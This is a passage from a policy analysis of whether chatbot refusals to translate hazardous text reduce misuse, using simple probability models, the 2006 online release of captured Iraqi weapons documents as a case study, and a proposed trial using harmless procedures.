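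A language model sold as a translator may translate harmful text as readily as an older translation engine, and do it better. Its training data determines whether it refuses, and the developer may have chosen that data without thinking about refusals.

### How much a chatbot's refusal changes

For a pair such as English and German, a chatbot's refusal has little effect on someone willing to spend another minute, because other engines translate the pair well. The same is true of Serbian, even though it has far fewer speakers. In Estonian and Icelandic, the effect depends on which chatbot refuses and which engines the user tries. The effect is probably largest in languages like Albanian and Bhojpuri, where the best chatbots are good and most alternatives are noticeably worse. In a language like Maasai, a refusal makes little difference because the chatbot's translation would have been unusable.

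People who favor refusing can reply that some users will not try a second tool. Suppose that one in ten gives up after a refusal. The effect is then

*V(c) − (1 − q) × max V(a)*

where *q* is the share who give up. With the invented values for German, this is 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.92, or about 0.12, four times the original gain of 0.03. For Amharic it rises only from 0.35 to about 0.38. If users are easily discouraged, most of what a refusal achieves in a well-served language comes from the inconvenience.

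However, a refusal is unlikely to stop someone who has spent weeks preparing an attack, though it might stop a person who only wanted to understand an unpleasant message. Delay is most valuable for instructions on self-harm, because a suicidal crisis can pass. A chatbot's refusal can also include a helpline number, while a dedicated engine provides neither the delay nor the number.

A refusal may also push a malicious user toward a tool that makes more mistakes. Refusing therefore has a real advantage in a language where the engine gets one instruction in three wrong, as Google Translate did in Farsi. But the same mistakes affect an investigator trying to work out what a suspect has written, and the investigator may be no better able than the suspect's accomplice to tell which sentence is wrong.

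Refusing a translation request could make misuse easier or harder to detect. A refused request gives the chatbot's developer a reason to look more closely at the account, and a user who then tries several other services leaves a record with each of them. But if the user switches to running NLLB on a laptop, no company sees the text, though the translation is worse.

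## The Iraqi weapons documents of 2006 and what translation adds to hazardous text

In March 2006, the US government began posting captured Iraqi documents online, most of them in Arabic. Politicians who had pressed for the release hoped the public would translate them. In November the government closed the site after The New York Times asked about nuclear weapons research among the documents. The most alarming papers were probably in English already, so the case is less useful as a warning about translating hazardous text than for working out which obstacles a translation removes and which it leaves in place.

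### An archive for volunteers to translate

American and allied forces had seized the documents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 16, 2006, the office of John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, released the first nine on a military website. According to *U.S. Releases First Of Seized Iraqi Papers* (Pincus, 2006), the rest were in Arabic and untranslated, and the office planned to upload them as officials cleared them.

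Peter Hoekstra, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, had led the campaign for the release. *Iraqi Documents Are Put on Web, and Search Is On* (Shane, 2006) reported that he wanted internet users to do translation and analysis that might take the government decades. At an April hearing, Representative Dana Rohrabacher applauded the effort to have the documents "translated by private citizens" (House Committee on International Relations, *The Iraqi Documents*, 2006). Daniel Butler, from Negroponte's office, described the purpose more broadly as exploiting the collection quickly and extensively.

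Rohrabacher said the archive held 48,000 boxes and more than 2 million pages, while Hoekstra put the total at 120 million pages. Hoekstra's figure is more plausible because it works out to 2,500 pages per box, compared with about 42 for Rohrabacher's.

The New York Times published its findings on November 3 in an article by William Broad. The article appears in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 538* (2006). The government had closed the site the night before. Negroponte's office said it had suspended access while it checked that the content was suitable for the public. Kerr also quotes this statement in *Problems With Iraq, Weapons Persist*. The site was still offline on November 14, when the Washington Examiner's *Unfounded Assumptions* (2006) expressed doubt that it would return.

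### How dangerous the papers were

About a dozen of the documents described Iraq's nuclear weapons research before the 1991 Gulf War. Experts who examined them for Broad said they went beyond what was public. Ray Kidder, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons design laboratory, said parts of them would help countries that wanted such weapons. A senior European diplomat called the material a "cookbook".

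A senior American intelligence official said the papers showed where the Iraqis had failed and how to get around those failures. He compared them to a road map that is useful "only if you already have a car". He said they might help Iran or another country with a serious weapons program, but probably not terrorists.

Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, was more skeptical. He had searched the site two weeks before it closed and found about 18 documents on nuclear weapons. In a Boston Globe article included in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal, Issue No. 539* (2006), he described them as a mixture of real data and material borrowed from foreign literature. His newsletter, Secrecy News, pointed out in *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* that the basics of building nuclear weapons had been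 public for decades.

Hoekstra dismissed the papers as "decades-old information" in his *Hoekstra Statement on DOCEX*, issued on November 3, 2006 but misdated 2005. The Washington Examiner's *False Alarm* said it was unclear whether the papers could help Iran. But four Democratic senators wrote in *Dem Senators Demand Answers on Nuke Disclosures* (Reid, Levin and colleagues, 2006) that the release could help both terrorists and rogue states acquire weapons designs.

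Politics does not explain all of the alarm, although the dispute came days before congressional elections. Scientists at Livermore had complained about the papers two weeks before the site closed, and the government had quietly removed two of them. In the spring, it had also removed a document on chemical weapons after United Nations inspectors objected. Aftergood was right that much about nuclear weapons was already public, but the Livermore scientists were better placed to recognize details that were not.

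It is less clear whether the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had warned the government. European diplomats told The New York Times that it had. The American ambassador's spokesman denied this, and an IAEA official later told Kerr that the agency had discussed its concerns only internally before the article appeared.

### Hazardous papers already in English

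An English-speaking reader could probably have used at least several of the nuclear documents without a translator. Broad does not give the language of each one, but he writes that the archive's English documents included reports Iraq had prepared for UN inspectors. Diplomats told him that some of the nuclear papers were identical to ones Iraq had given the Security Council in 2002. The Council had received versions with the sensitive details removed, while the website published them in full. Hoekstra's staff thought some of the papers might even be internal IAEA documents.

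Arabic linguists had given all the Arabic documents at least a quick review, but knowing Arabic does not tell a reviewer which technical details are secret. An official at the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons said that, to the best of his knowledge, it had reviewed none of the nuclear papers. Weapons scientists and inspectors found them after they were online. Having the papers in English rather than Arabic may have helped these experts notice the danger, but it also meant that more English-speaking readers could misuse them.

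### Reading and searching an archive

The US government's experience shows that someone can possess a text without having access to its contents. It had held the boxes for three years, yet Hoekstra said officials had reviewed only 1 percent of the pages. He presumably meant a thorough review, since Butler had testified that every document had received at least a quick look. A translation lets a reader understand the words, but in a large archive the reader must first find the right document.

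Suppose a site holds *N* documents in a language the user cannot read, and *k* of them are relevant. If a translator works through them in random order, the expected number they must read to find the first relevant one is

*(N + 1) / (k + 1)*

If 12 of 5,000 documents are relevant, someone reading them in random order will go through about 385 on average to find the first relevant one. At ten minutes each, that takes about 64 hours. If software translates the whole collection, the user can instead search for a word in their own language. For someone looking for hazardous material, this may help more than a better translation of any one page.

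The government had already done some of this work by adding English descriptions, but these were not always reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Captured Iraqi Documents Look Strangely Familiar* recounts that one supposed Iraqi intelligence file was a printout of an article from the Federation's own website, with a handwritten Arabic cover page. The government's summary described it as a document about the structure of Iraqi intelligence. Anyone who relies on a summary to choose what to read can be misled in the same way, even if an AI wrote the summary.

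Translation software has also made it feasible to translate Hoekstra's 120 million pages without large numbers of volunteers, though scanned pages and handwriting would slow the work. At 250 words a page, the archive would contain 30 billion words, fewer than people translate with Google's products in an average day. Speed matters much less for a single manual, because someone who spends months planning an attack gains little from receiving a translation a few days sooner.

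A translation can also spread to people who would never have looked for the original. The website attracted bloggers, translators and amateur historians, and some intelligence officials feared that amateurs would translate individual documents and use them out of context. Once someone posts an English version of an Arabic document, others can read it without knowing Arabic or using a translation tool, so a chatbot's refusal to translate the original would not keep the contents from them.

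### Materials, skill and faulty instructions

Someone who knows how a weapon works still needs the materials to build it. Secrecy News made this point by contrasting the uproar over the Iraqi papers with a proposal, published the week before, to export about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Canada. The newsletter considered trade in actual bomb-grade material the more serious issue, but The New York Times had not reported the proposal.

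A translation does not provide practical skill either. The USAF Counterproliferation Center's journal also includes a Washington Post article about Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani microbiologist who, according to American officials, worked on anthrax for al-Qaeda. Rauf had an advanced degree and traveled through Europe looking for spores and equipment. American officials did not know exactly what he had achieved, and coalition forces found basic laboratories in Afghanistan but no evidence that anyone had produced biological weapons there. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert, thought Rauf might in theory have succeeded if he had kept trying in the laboratory, and a translated paper could not have replaced that work.

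An accurate translation also preserves mistakes in the original. Iraq never built a nuclear bomb, and accurately translating one of its failed designs would not fix it. According to the intelligence official, the papers were valuable because they recorded ways around the failures. A translation could pass that information on to new readers only because Iraqi scientists had written it down.

The original may even be a fake. Butler told the House committee that he had helped check five doubtful documents, four of which were probably forgeries. Translating a forged manual makes it easier to read but no more reliable. Translation may still help a reader detect an error, because someone who can read two manuals can see where they disagree. Correcting the error would go beyond translation.

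A simple model combines these obstacles. Let *r₀* be the chance that someone can understand a text without a translation tool and *r₁* the chance with one. Let *o* be the chance that they have everything else they need, including a sound design. The increase in their chance of success is

*(r₁ − r₀) × o*

The table applies this to three invented cases.

| Reader and aim | *r₀* | *r₁* | *o* | Increase in chance of success |
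|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, nuclear weapon | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.3 points |
| Small group, nuclear weapon | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.00001 | 0.00055 points |
| One person, simple weapon | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 5.5 points |

Translation adds little for the government, which can build the weapon but already has translators, or for the small group, which lacks almost everything else it needs. It adds most for the person making a simple weapon, because language is one of the few remaining obstacles. These increases do not measure overall risk, since a nuclear weapon could kill far more people. They also reflect the benefit of having any translation at all. The benefit of having a chatbot, compared with not having one, would be smaller in most major languages.

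### When a published text is available

One view is that a chatbot adds little danger by translating a text that is already public. Anyone can copy a text from an open website, and a determined reader can usually find a person or program to translate it. Hoekstra made a similar but weaker argument when he said that Saddam Hussein's government had already possessed the nuclear information. Iraq's possession of the papers did not give them to Iran or anyone else.

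The other view is that a text is not available to a group if nobody in it can read the language. Hoekstra's own campaign supports this view. He argued that the public should translate the Arabic documents because the government could not get through them, so he was treating unread pages as information still to be discovered, even though he treated the nuclear papers as information that had already gotten out.

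Both views can be right about different readers. If each member of a group independently has probability *p* of knowing the language, the chance that nobody knows it is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of members. With *p* at 5 percent, a lone individual has a 95 percent chance of being unable to read the text, but a group of 20 has only a 36 percent chance. Members of real groups often share a background, so the chance for a group whose members all speak the same language would be higher.

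After Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program, American intelligence officials found Chinese-language papers there on how to design a small nuclear warhead. A Washington Times article in the same issue of the USAF Counterproliferation Center's journal says that American officials thought a Pakistani smuggling network had sold the papers. The article does not say whether Libyan scientists could read them or had them translated. The case shows that weapons documents do reach countries that use another language, but not that the language slowed Libya down. A government could have hired a translator, but before good translation software existed, one person working secretly would have had more difficulty getting the papers translated.

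### A trial of translated instructions

Fu, Jan, Chu and their colleagues measured whether models would translate harmful text, and the hospital studies measured whether translations kept their meaning. Neither kind of experiment measured how much translation helps people carry out technical instructions. A trial could test this with harmless procedures that have similar demands, such as assembling an unfamiliar electronic device from parts.

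The participants would be English speakers who know none of the source languages. Half would have technical training and half would not, because experience may help people to notice and repair a bad translation. The instructions would come in German, Arabic and Amharic, to cover languages that translation engines handle well and badly. For each language, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of five groups:

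- the original text, with no translation tool
- a translation from a dedicated engine
- a translation from a chatbot that may only translate
- a chatbot that may also answer questions about the text
- a professional human translation

The main outcome would be the share of participants who complete the procedure correctly, judged by someone who doesn't know their group. The difference between the engine group and the translation-only chatbot group would measure what the chatbot adds beyond the engine. The difference between the two chatbot groups would show how much the limit on answering questions matters. Some copies could contain a deliberate mistake, to test whether participants notice it and whether the chatbot corrects it. In a separate task, participants would have to find three relevant documents in a foreign-language collection of 500.

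The number of participants depends on how large the difference is. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²*

where *a* and *b* are the success rates in the two groups. The invented values used earlier for chatbots and online engines were 0.95 and 0.92 for German, and 0.60 and 0.25 for Amharic. At those rates, a trial would need about 1,055 people per group for German but only 28 for Amharic. Comparing people with and without technical training would require more.

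Such a trial would leave out some of the difficulties attackers face, including the need for secrecy and the danger of the materials. Paid volunteers might also give up sooner than someone preparing an attack. The comparison between groups would still be informative. If a chatbot gave no advantage over an engine on a harmless procedure, it would be unlikely to give a large one on a hazardous procedure of similar difficulty in the same language.
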